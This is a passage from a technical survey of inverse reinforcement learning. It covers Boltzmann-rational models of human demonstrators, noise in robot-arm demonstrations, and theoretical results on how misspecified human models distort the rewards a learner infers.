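This difference affects predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same road. If Q is calculated assuming optimal behaviour after the first choice, each first road has a probability of 50%, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each. In the maximum entropy model, each route gets a third.

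The trajectory formula also needs care when an action's outcome is uncertain, as it is for anyone with an unsteady hand. Gleave and Toyer warn that extending the formula by multiplying exp(θ·f(τ)) by the probability of the outcomes in the trajectory makes the modelled person seek risk. Suppose an operator can lift a cup over an obstacle for a certain return of 1, or slide it past the obstacle with an even chance of 4 or, if the cup falls, −10. Sliding has an expected return of −3, but the extended formula predicts that the operator slides the cup 91% of the time, because exp(4) is much larger than the other terms. Making the fall worse would not lower this figure, so a learner using the formula could not explain a preference for lifting by fear of a fall. Soft value iteration, which averages over outcomes before taking the exponential, predicts sliding 2% of the time. Gleave and Toyer call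 the version of IRL that uses it maximum causal entropy IRL.

### Why the partition function needs an approximation

In a continuous space, the sum in Z becomes an integral over every possible trajectory:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(θ·f(τ)) dτ.

This integral has an exact solution for the simple reach but not for most tasks, and soft value iteration on a grid quickly requires too much computation. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a grid with only ten values for each would contain 10¹⁴ states.

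One approach estimates the integral from samples. The learner draws N trajectories from a distribution q that it can compute, and calculates

Z(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(θ·f(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this correction, called importance sampling. The method works only if the samples include the trajectories that contribute most to the integral. If a movement has 50 independent parts and only a tenth of the range of each part matters, a uniform random sample lands in the region that matters about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Researchers therefore sample from a policy that is already fairly good.

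In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) used a simpler approximation for a robot arm. They generated 1,500 trajectories by optimising the movement for random weights, then replaced the integral with a sum over these trajectories. They acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical justification, although it worked well in practice.

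*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* avoids sampling by approximating the total reward near each demonstration with a quadratic function. This is called the Laplace approximation. If g is the slope of the reward at the demonstrated actions, H is the matrix of its second derivatives and d is the number of action values, the log-likelihood is approximately

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

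Near a peak, H is negative, so the first term penalises rewards that slope steeply at the demonstration. The second term favours rewards with a sharp peak. Without the second term, a reward close to zero everywhere would fit any demonstration.

The first term is also less sensitive than inverse KKT to noise in steep directions. In the earlier example, an error of 0.01 in a fast wobble with curvature 1,000 changed the slope by 10. Inverse KKT squares this change, which gives 100, whereas the Laplace approximation also divides the square by the curvature, which gives 0.1.

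The approximation has two main limitations. First, it ignores distant alternatives, so a demonstration that passes to the left of a laptop provides no information about whether the person would have disliked passing to the right. Ignoring these alternatives helps when the person moves skilfully along a poorly chosen route. Second, the formula fails if a demonstration lies in a valley of the current reward instead of near a peak. The method fixes this by adding an artificial feature that creates a peak, then gradually reducing its weight to zero.

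*Diversity in Action* (2020) mentions a cruder option, which uses the recorded trajectories to stand in for all possible ones. This takes little computation, but it compares each demonstration only with other demonstrations, not with the poor movements that people avoided.

### One data set cannot separate β from the scale of the reward

If a learner doubles every reward and halves β, no probability changes, because the formula contains only the product of reward and β. The model therefore predicts the same behavior from a careful person with mild preferences as from a careless person with strong ones, and the learner cannot distinguish them by collecting more demonstrations of the same kind.

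Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention. Ziebart and colleagues in effect set β to 1. Bobu and colleagues require the weight vector to have length 1 so that they can compare β across sets of weights. In the reaching example, their convention gives weights of 0.995 and 0.0995 for both amounts of scatter, with β = 0.457 at 1 cm and β = 0.114 at 2 cm. The learner can compare these values, but neither measures how strongly the person feels about the task.

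Measuring β itself requires evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as choices whose stakes the researcher already knows. The same problem arises when people choose between options. The method in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first obtains only the product of β and the weights, then estimates β in a separate step.

In practice, designers often choose β themselves. If the learner can rescale the reward and has plenty of data, a β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere changes only the scale of the learned reward. The choice matters more when data is scarce. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated demonstrators with four levels of β in small grid worlds and trained its algorithm with each assumed value. With few demonstrations, the algorithm did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less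 reliable than it really was. A likely reason is that a learner using a high β treats each action as strong evidence, so a few accidental choices can mislead it.

A constant β also cannot represent changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model describes an inability to optimise the true reward, not learning or exploration. Modelling an operator who is still getting used to a controller may require a β that rises with practice. If the operator is still finding out what works, it may require a model in which their estimates of value improve.

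### The kind of noise that the model describes

Near the best action a*, the value of an action usually falls off like a parabola:

Q(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a*) − ½k(a − a*)².

The curvature k measures how costly errors are. Putting this into the Boltzmann formula gives

P(a | s) ∝ exp(−½βk(a − a*)²),

which is a bell curve centred on a* with variance 1/(βk). The model therefore predicts small errors where errors are costly and large errors where they are cheap. If misplacing a cup near the edge of a table costs four times as much as misplacing it by the same distance in the middle, the scatter should be half as large near the edge. The average loss from errors is ½k × 1/(βk) = 1/(2β), which is the same in both places.

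People adjust their precision to some extent, for example by slowing down for small targets, as Fitts's law describes. But motor noise does not necessarily shrink as the stakes rise. If the hand's scatter has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, the average loss is ½kσ², which grows in proportion to the stakes k. Signal-dependent noise grows with the size of the motor command, even if a larger movement needs just as much precision as a smaller one.

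A learner that assumes a fixed β can wrongly infer indifference from this physical noise. It infers a curvature of 1/(βσ²), so doubling the spread of a person's hand positions cuts the inferred importance of accuracy to a quarter. Suppose an operator's error is 2% of the distance moved. The standard deviation is then 6 mm for a 30 cm reach and 1 mm for a 5 cm reach. Even if accuracy matters equally in both, it appears 36 times less important in the long reach. A robot that had to place one cup at each distance in a limited time might then put nearly all its effort into placing the near one accurately.

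In the earlier example with 2 cm of scatter, the ratio between the penalties was still correct because the scatter reduced both by the same factor. The ratio becomes wrong when the learner estimates one penalty mainly from noisy movements and the other mainly from precise ones.

The model also handles sensor noise badly. If the cost function penalises squared jerk, a wobble three times as fast as another of the same size incurs 729 times the penalty, so the model predicts that the faster wobble will typically be √729 = 27 times smaller. But a position sensor with independent errors adds slow and fast wobbles of equal size. The recording then contains far more fast wobble than the model predicts for someone who dislikes jerk, and the learner may infer that the person does not mind jerk.

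These failures have a common cause. In the Boltzmann model, the person chooses imperfectly but carries out the choice exactly. Execution noise instead moves the hand after the choice. If both occur and are independent, the variance of the movement is

1/(βk) + σₘ²,

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the execution noise. With 1 mm of choice noise and 3 mm of execution noise, the variance is 10 mm². A learner that attributes all of it to choice infers a tenth of the true stakes.

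Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that a person may always choose the best action, but based partly on advantages and disadvantages that the researcher cannot see. If these hidden terms are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the person's choices appear to follow the Boltzmann formula. The scale of the hidden terms, written σ, equals 1/β. A low β can therefore reflect either unreliable choices or good reasons that are missing from the data. This interpretation suits choices between a few separate options better than choices between reaches of 10.0 cm and 10.1 cm, which would rarely have unrelated hidden advantages.

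### An experiment that separated choice from execution

*Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* shows how to measure the two kinds of noise separately. Ten people moved a robotic handle towards one of four overlapping targets, each 1 cm wide and 15 cm away. They had to finish the movement within 300 ms. In some blocks of trials, they also had to start within 300 ms of seeing which target to hit. In others, each person had their own shorter limit for starting.

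The researchers measured execution noise in other blocks, where the same target appeared every time and people had a full second to start. With no target to select, they treated the remaining scatter as execution noise. Their model then described the choice of an aim point a for target w as

p(a | w) ∝ p(a) exp(βV(w, a)).

V(w, a) is the probability of hitting the target when aiming at a, given the person's execution noise. p(a) describes where the person tends to aim before seeing the target. In this model, β reflects how much planning the person does in the time available.

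Participants started moving after an average of 154 ms under the short limit and 202 ms under the longer one. Under the short limit, their movements were more scattered and their peak speed was about 4% higher, but the extra scatter remained when the researchers compared only movements of similar speed. The time for executing the movement was the same under both limits, so the researchers attributed the difference mainly to planning.

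Performance was close to the best the model allowed for the amount of planning, with average efficiencies above 92% when all targets were equally likely. It was well below the model's prediction without execution noise, so choice noise alone could not explain the results.

The experiment also tested whether β stays constant when the task changes. When one target became more likely than the others, the estimates of β did not change significantly (p = 0.477). With ten people and imprecise estimates, this is weak evidence that β is constant. The researchers also knew the reward, which was hitting the target. If a learner has to infer the reward, an operator could still begin by repeating some movements towards a marked spot, as in the single-target blocks, so that the learner can estimate σₘ² and subtract it from the scatter in the real task.

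### Reading low confidence from β

Bobu and colleagues estimate β together with the weights instead of fixing it. They call the estimate situational confidence because it indicates how well the robot can explain what a person did in a particular situation. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. After each demonstration, it multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of the demonstration under that combination, then rescales the results to add up to one.

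If some set of weights explains the movement well, the robot's belief concentrates on those weights and a high β. Otherwise, its belief spreads across all the weights at the lowest values of β. At β = 0, every movement is equally probable whatever the weights. The robot therefore learns nothing from the demonstration, which is safer than adopting whichever wrong explanation fits best.

They tested this with 12 people, who physically guided a seven-joint arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features: the efficiency of the movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The results depended on what the researchers asked people to do:

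| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights |
| Keep away from your own body, a feature the robot lacked | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | Some paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered |
| Keep close to the table | One demonstration was often ambiguous, but all 12 together gave the correct weights |

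In the laptop task, two people came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its belief still peaked at the correct weights, but at a β of about 1, compared with 100 from a good single demonstration. In the table task, people lowered the cup gradually, while the reward favoured lowering it immediately. Part of the apparent noise was a mismatch between the researchers' formula and what people understood by "close to the table".

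Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, in which a person pushes the robot while it moves. To estimate β quickly, the robot compares the push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = d / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)).

Here d is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. If the robot's model includes only height above the table and a person pushes mostly sideways, a much smaller downward push would have had the same effect on height. The estimated β is then low, and the robot largely ignores the correction.

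This method does not teach the robot a missing feature, but it can limit the damage from lacking one. In a study with 12 participants, when people corrected a feature that the robot lacked, the method brought the robot's behaviour closer to the desired behaviour than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When the robot already had the feature, the two approaches did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the method, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task.

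### Is it noise or a missing feature?

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when β is low, their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the Boltzmann model itself. An operator with strong motor noise could therefore produce a low β even if the robot knows every relevant feature.

Repeated demonstrations can help distinguish random noise from a missing feature. With random noise, the robot's belief should gradually concentrate on one set of weights at a moderate β, as it did in the table task. A missing feature makes the demonstrations deviate consistently from the robot's best explanation. Suppose people keep the cup 3 cm further from their bodies than that explanation predicts, with a scatter of 1 cm. After 25 independent demonstrations, the average has a standard error of 0.2 cm, so chance is unlikely to explain the 3 cm difference.

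A consistent deviation could also come from a habitual overshoot, so the layout has to vary to distinguish the two causes. If the person moves to the other side of the table and the cup's path bends the other way, the person's position probably matters to them. If the deviation instead follows the direction or speed of the movement, a motor error is more likely. Varying the layout also helps separate correlated features, such as the body and the laptop in the robot-arm experiment. Trials with a marked target can show how much scatter remains when the operator's aim is known.

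Even when the robot has all the relevant features, the operator may attend to some and neglect others. For instance, a person carrying a knife might reliably avoid the stove but pay less attention to someone standing nearby. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by giving each feature its own β. However, each β multiplies its feature's weight in the reward formula, so inattention and indifference have the same effect on the demonstrations.

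Merker and colleagues therefore use the variance in the demonstrations to look for poorly demonstrated features, and ask a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in the uncertain features and asks which they prefer. The person's answers do not depend on how steadily they can move an arm. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, starting from this diagnosis of uncertain features improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method of choosing questions.

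### Why the Boltzmann model is still the default

The model gives every possible demonstration some probability, so a small slip cannot rule out the true reward, as it could if the demonstrator were assumed to be exactly optimal. The model needs only one extra parameter, and the gradient of its likelihood has a simple form. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that methods based on maximum causal entropy had scaled to complex simulated control tasks, while Bayesian IRL, which keeps track of every plausible reward, had worked only in fairly simple environments. Merker and colleagues still assumed Boltzmann-rational demonstrations in 2026.

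The model fits best when people choose between distinct options and their physical movements hardly affect the record. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on taxi routes in Pittsburgh. From about 13,000 recorded trips by 25 drivers, they discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They learned the weights from a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the routes of the others:

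| Method | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model of each turn, using the cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning searches for a reward that makes the demonstrated routes clearly better than all others, and such a reward is hard to find when drivers are imperfect. Both Boltzmann methods did better, though they differed little from each other.

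Rawat and Rust describe a much larger application in Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. In both cases, the data recorded which roads people took. A driver whose hands wobble on the steering wheel still takes the same road, so execution noise barely affects the data.

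## Can a slightly wrong model of the person give a very wrong reward?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how quickly the learned reward gets worse as the model's error grows. If the reward's error stays in proportion to the model's, an approximate model may be good enough, and improving it will improve the reward. But if a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, even an excellent model can still lead to a very wrong reward.

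*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) identifies conditions under which the error in the learned reward stays in proportion to the error in the human model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), by contrast, concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward. The two papers can both be right because they allow different rewards and measure errors differently.

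### A worst case for continuous actions

Hong and colleagues measure the mismatch between the person and the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = E[log π*(a | s) − log π̃(a | s)].

Here π* is the person's true policy, π̃ is the policy the learner assumes, and the average is over the person's actions. D is zero when the two policies are identical. If a person picks the better of two actions 80% of the time and the model predicts 75%, D is about 0.007.

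Their instability theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. However small a divergence from the assumed model we allow, there is a possible person who stays within it in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. For that person, the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

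In their example, a person chooses a single action a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). People with θ near 0 prefer actions near 0, and those with θ near 1 prefer actions near 1. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, so when it observes one action close to 1, it infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 overvalue a tiny interval around that action. The action is then evidence that θ is close to 0, so the learner's estimate is off by almost the whole range of θ.

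Hong and colleagues multiply the probability in this interval by a billion, but a milder quirk can also make the inferred reward very wrong. Suppose the action is a position on a table 1 m long, and the learner sees the hand stop at 99 cm. If the quirk triples the probability of stopping within 5 mm of that point, the divergence is only about 0.0075. Yet the Boltzmann learner infers a θ near 1, while a learner that knew about the quirk would infer a θ near 0.

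The construction is adversarial because it starts from the recorded actions and then places a quirk on exactly those actions. The recording is also unrepresentative, because the person stops within 5 mm of the 99 cm mark in only 1.7% of attempts, even though no point is more likely. In 1,000 attempts, about 17 would end there, compared with the 6 that the Boltzmann model predicts, and the rest would lead the learner to a value of θ close to 0. This construction is harder with a short list of actions, because the most likely of ten actions must have a probability of at least 10%.

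### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues' stability theorem concerns the average over data sets that the person might produce:

E[|θ̃ − θ*|²] ≤ (2/c) E[D].

θ* is the list of true reward parameters and θ̃ is the list that the learner infers. The divergence is averaged over the states that the person visits, using the true reward. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

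The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. This condition requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, to bend downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of −c or less. The curve then has at most one peak, and the peak cannot be too flat.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters that give the person's actions the highest average log-probability. Because this average curves downwards around its peak, moving from the learner's parameters to the true ones lowers it by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. The average can't fall by more than D, which is how far the true parameters fall short of a perfect fit. The squared distance is therefore at most 2D/c.

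Suppose an operator wants the cup at position θ. The learner assumes that landing positions follow a bell curve centred on θ with standard deviation σ, but the operator actually overshoots by 1 cm on average. With distances in centimetres, c = 1/σ² and D = 1/(2σ²).

| Scatter σ | Divergence D | 2/c | Limit on the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 2 | 0.5 cm² | 1 cm² |
| 2 cm | 0.125 | 8 cm² | 1 cm² |

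The learner's actual error is 1 cm in both cases, so the bound is exact. But the divergence is 16 times smaller for the unsteady operator, because the overshoot is smaller relative to the scatter. A model can therefore predict a noisy person's behaviour well and still give the wrong reward.

More demonstrations would not remove this error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under a wrong behavioural model, the data still imply a well-defined reward, but it need not be the person's own. Errors from some other mistakes do shrink with more data. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tested demonstrators who were still discovering which of four options gave the highest reward. When the reward learner was wrong about how uncertain they had been at the start, its errors were largest early on and generally shrank as observations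 accumulated.

The constant c can also be very small. For a single Boltzmann decision where the reward is a weighted sum of features, c depends on how much the features vary among the actions the model predicts. In the earlier example of a path that never comes near a laptop, c is close to zero, so the bound allows almost any error in the laptop's weight.

Log-concavity can fail even in a simple task. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine cells in which going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best action when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. If the only alternative is worth 6, a Boltzmann-rational person goes up 98% of the time at θ = 0 and θ = 10, but only 27% of the time at θ = 5. Seeing the person go up therefore supports θ = 0 and θ = 10 equally well, and a small error in the model of the person could switch the learner's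 estimate from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two human biases. If the person misjudges how the environment responds to actions, the limit is

2|A|R_max Δ/(1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and Δ measures the error in the person's beliefs. If the person instead discounts future rewards too steeply, the limit is proportional to the error in the discount factor. These results guarantee proportionality, but the constants can be enormous. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the first limit is 75,000Δ. A belief error of 0.01 then gives a limit of 750, which is far too large to be useful.

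### Gridworlds, a landing game and ten people

Experiments can show whether typical errors are smaller than these limits. Hong and colleagues first simulated people moving through three 8 × 4 grids. Each person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or go past lava to a more distant goal worth 3. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction.

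Some simulated people underestimated this chance, so they favoured the dangerous route to the goal. Others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. As the researchers increased either bias, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. In one grid, the reward error rose especially fast as the person's beliefs became less accurate, but so did the divergence. The divergence in behaviour predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

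The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. States and actions were continuous, and each data set contained 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The reward error again grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

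Finally, ten people played a version with a few discrete actions, which made it easier to control. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a policy to imitate them. They then gave the learner a series of models of the player between near-optimal play and this imitation policy. The reward error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

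This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The learner had only one number to infer, so it could not confuse one feature with another. The series of models also ended at the policy the researchers treated as the truth, so some improvement was likely. In the human test, people chose between a few separate actions, so it gives little evidence about execution noise in continuous movement.

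### When are two rewards close?

Skalse and Abate object to three parts of this analysis. It assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. It relies on log-concavity without establishing when to expect it. It also measures the reward error as the Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers, which may have little to do with how a robot would behave.

To see the last problem, suppose an operator can put a cup 2, 5 or 8 cm from the edge of a table. Compare three rewards for these positions:

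| Reward for 2, 5 and 8 cm | Euclidean distance from the first reward | STARC distance from the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 33.7 | 0 |
| 1.9, 2, 2.1 | 1.6 | 1 |

The second reward is far from the first in Euclidean distance but ranks the positions identically. The third is much closer but reverses the ranking.

The last column shows the distance that Skalse and Abate use, called STARC. Its calculation has three steps:

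1. For each reward, find all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. Choose the one with the smallest numbers, meaning the smallest sum of squares. In the table, this amounts to subtracting the average, which turns 3, 2, 1 into 1, 0, −1.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that the scale of the reward no longer matters.
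3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

A STARC distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated rewards, meaning those at right angles to each other after the second step, are about 0.7 apart. Regret is the value lost by optimising the wrong reward. Relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, the worst-case regret is small if and only if the STARC distance is small.

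### Why a small change in behaviour can reverse the reward

Skalse and Abate use this distance to ask when a behavioural model is robust to perturbation, meaning that any small change in the person's behaviour causes only a small error in the reward. They prove that a model is robust only if it meets a separation condition, under which rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart.

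The proof starts with two very different rewards for which the model predicts almost the same behaviour. Suppose a person with either reward behaves as the model predicts for the other. Their behaviour is always close to what the model predicts for their true reward, but a learner using the model infers the other reward.

No continuous behavioural model meets the separation condition if the learner allows every reward. In a continuous model, such as the Boltzmann model, a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. For example, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 and two options worth 0.01 and −0.01 picks the first 50.5% of the time. With the values reversed, they pick it 49.5% of the time. The two rewards are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but the behaviour differs by one percentage point. A learner would need about 10,000 choices to reduce the standard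 error of its estimate to half a point.

Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem. Adding 10 to both options' rewards makes them 10.01 and 9.99 without changing the person's choices. Skalse and Abate's proof uses potential shaping in the same way.

If the person really is almost indifferent, reversing their preference does them almost no harm. STARC doesn't show this, because it removes the scale of the reward. But the learner may not know that the person is almost indifferent. Someone with β = 0.001 who values one option 20 units above the other also chooses it 50.5% of the time. For an operator this unreliable, a tiny error in the model could reverse a preference that matters a lot.

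The theorem would not apply if the learner knew that the person's preferences, multiplied by β, were neither very weak nor very strong. In a finite environment, Boltzmann policies for clearly different rewards would then differ by some minimum amount. The upper limit matters because someone who almost never makes mistakes reveals little about how the inferior options compare with each other.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

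The learner's model also includes a discount factor and a description of how the environment responds to actions (the dynamics). Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, however slightly, a STARC distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. This holds for every behavioural model whose predictions are unaffected by the reward changes described in the first step of STARC, including exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

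A small error in the discount factor, γ, can lead to a very wrong reward because of potential shaping. Suppose an operator can set a cup down directly or pause above the table first. Now suppose we add 990 to the reward for moving to the pause and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. If γ = 0.99, the changes cancel, since 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so a learner that assumes this value cannot distinguish the two rewards. But if the right value is 0.98, the altered reward gives pausing an extra 990 − 980 = 10 units, which may be enough to make a robot pause every time. Larger changes would give a larger bonus.

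The result for dynamics works like the earlier wet table example, but Skalse and Abate give a more striking case. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives +1 for all three movements. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1 on this grid, so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent would get +1 for going right under the first reward and −1 under the second.

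People often misjudge dynamics; for example, Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate the effects of inertia. A learner that assumes its operator understands the robot perfectly then interprets the operator's actions using the wrong dynamics, even if its own description of the robot is accurate.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate had expected that nearly correct values would give similar optimal policies. Their later theorems show that this isn't guaranteed when the learner may choose any reward, but they don't show that a practical algorithm would choose a strange one. A learner that prefers small rewards would have no reason to add 990 to one step and subtract 1,000 from another.

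### One wrong β is harmless, but a varying β is not

More reassuringly, the 2023 paper shows that if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner assumes the wrong β, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. Only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour, so the error changes only the reward's scale.

The reward's scale matters if the robot trades reward against randomness. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses that case and finds that the demonstrator's policy, when evaluated with the learner's β, falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows with the square of the mismatch in β, so a small error in β does little damage.

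Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking. The result requires β to be the same in every state, but people are more precise in some states than in others. Suppose an operator carries a cup and then puts it down, with one good and one bad option at each stage, and is less reliable when carrying.

| Stage | True cost of the bad option | Operator's β | How often the operator picks it | Cost inferred with β = 1 |
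|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 1 |
| Putting down | 1 | 2 | 12% | 2 |

A mistake while carrying the cup is actually twice as bad as one while putting it down, but the learner infers the reverse. No single β corrects this, because changing β multiplies both penalties by the same factor. Signal-dependent noise could cause this reversal if the operator makes large, fast movements at one stage and small, slow ones at the other.

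The best policy is still correct in this example because the good option has the higher inferred value at each stage. Skalse and Abate proved a more general result for finite sets of actions. The Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes, as long as the person might take any action but is most likely to take the best one in every state.

This is useful for a robot that can carry out the best policy in the same environment. It helps less if the robot has to compromise, for instance when it has time to be careful at only one stage. It also doesn't cover an operator who habitually overshoots, since that operator's most likely action isn't the best one. By contrast, Skalse and Abate found that the assumption of exact optimality isn't robust to any misspecification.

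### How the two conclusions fit together

The theorems make different assumptions:

| | Hong and colleagues: stability | Skalse and Abate: lack of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards allowed | Rewards with parameters that the data determine uniquely | Every reward, or nearly every reward |
| States and actions | Finite or continuous | Finite |
| Data | Average over the data sets that the person might produce | The person's exact policy |
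| Reward error | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| Result | A limit on the average error | No guarantee that covers every reward |

The discount factor shows how much the first row matters. In Hong and colleagues' grids, the learner could change only the value of the goal. It could not add 990 to one step and subtract 1,000 from the next, so the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's theorem did not arise. A neural network that can assign any reward to any step is much closer to the situation Skalse and Abate describe.

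The two measures of error also agree under some conditions. Skalse and Abate show that a Euclidean error does little harm if it is small relative to the length of the reward after the first step of STARC. An error of up to about 10% of that length keeps the STARC distance below 0.1. Hong and colleagues' bound is therefore most meaningful for strong preferences, since the same error can reverse the ranking when preferences are weak.

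For a person steering a robot, the average case is usually more relevant than the adversarial one, because no one designs an operator's habits to fool the learner. But the average case protects the learner only if it uses a short list of features that the demonstrations clearly distinguish, and if the true reward can be built from those features. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that it is hard to be sure the restricted set still contains the true reward. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

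### Can simplicity separate errors from goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their errors, so inferring both together is not a reliable way for a learner to avoid a wrong model. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's errors, a "planner". Some planner connects any behaviour to any reward, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward was. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward unless the learner assumes something about the planner. More data would not help, since the argument already supposes that the learner knows the person's policy perfectly.

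Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this standard, three absurd explanations do very well:

- The person wants nothing and just follows a fixed pattern of behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
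- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

Some explanations of a person's behaviour are barely longer than a description of the behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length. For example, an operator who keeps a cup from falling may be moving skilfully to keep it safe, or may want it to fall and consistently choose the worst way to make it fall.

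Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of human irrationality would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that no one has found a simple way to derive a person's goals from their behaviour.

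This part of the argument can be challenged. Human behaviour is itself complicated, so the sensible explanation could be complex without a shorter one existing. If goals and errors really do produce the behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to describe it. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that description. But this challenge does not rule out the opposite explanation, which remains about as simple as the sensible one.

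Another objection is that the argument would also count against preferring simple theories in physics, where that preference seems to work well. Physicists, too, could move complexity from the laws of nature into the starting conditions of the universe. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, notes that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use. Rewards are different, because a robot that believes the operator wants the cup to fall will act differently from one that believes the opposite, even if both predict the operator's movements equally well. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between attributing aims to people to predict what they will do and attributing aims to help achieve them.

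Preferring simpler explanations probably helps identify random movement errors. If a cup lands 3.1 cm from the edge on one attempt and 4.4 cm on the next, an unsteady hand is a simpler explanation than the operator wanting a different position each time. This preference doesn't help identify a constant error, because "aims for 4 cm and goes 1 cm too far" is no simpler than "aims for 3 cm".

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, but they conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", beliefs about people's goals or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Asking operators to explain themselves also relies on a normative assumption, that they mean what they say.

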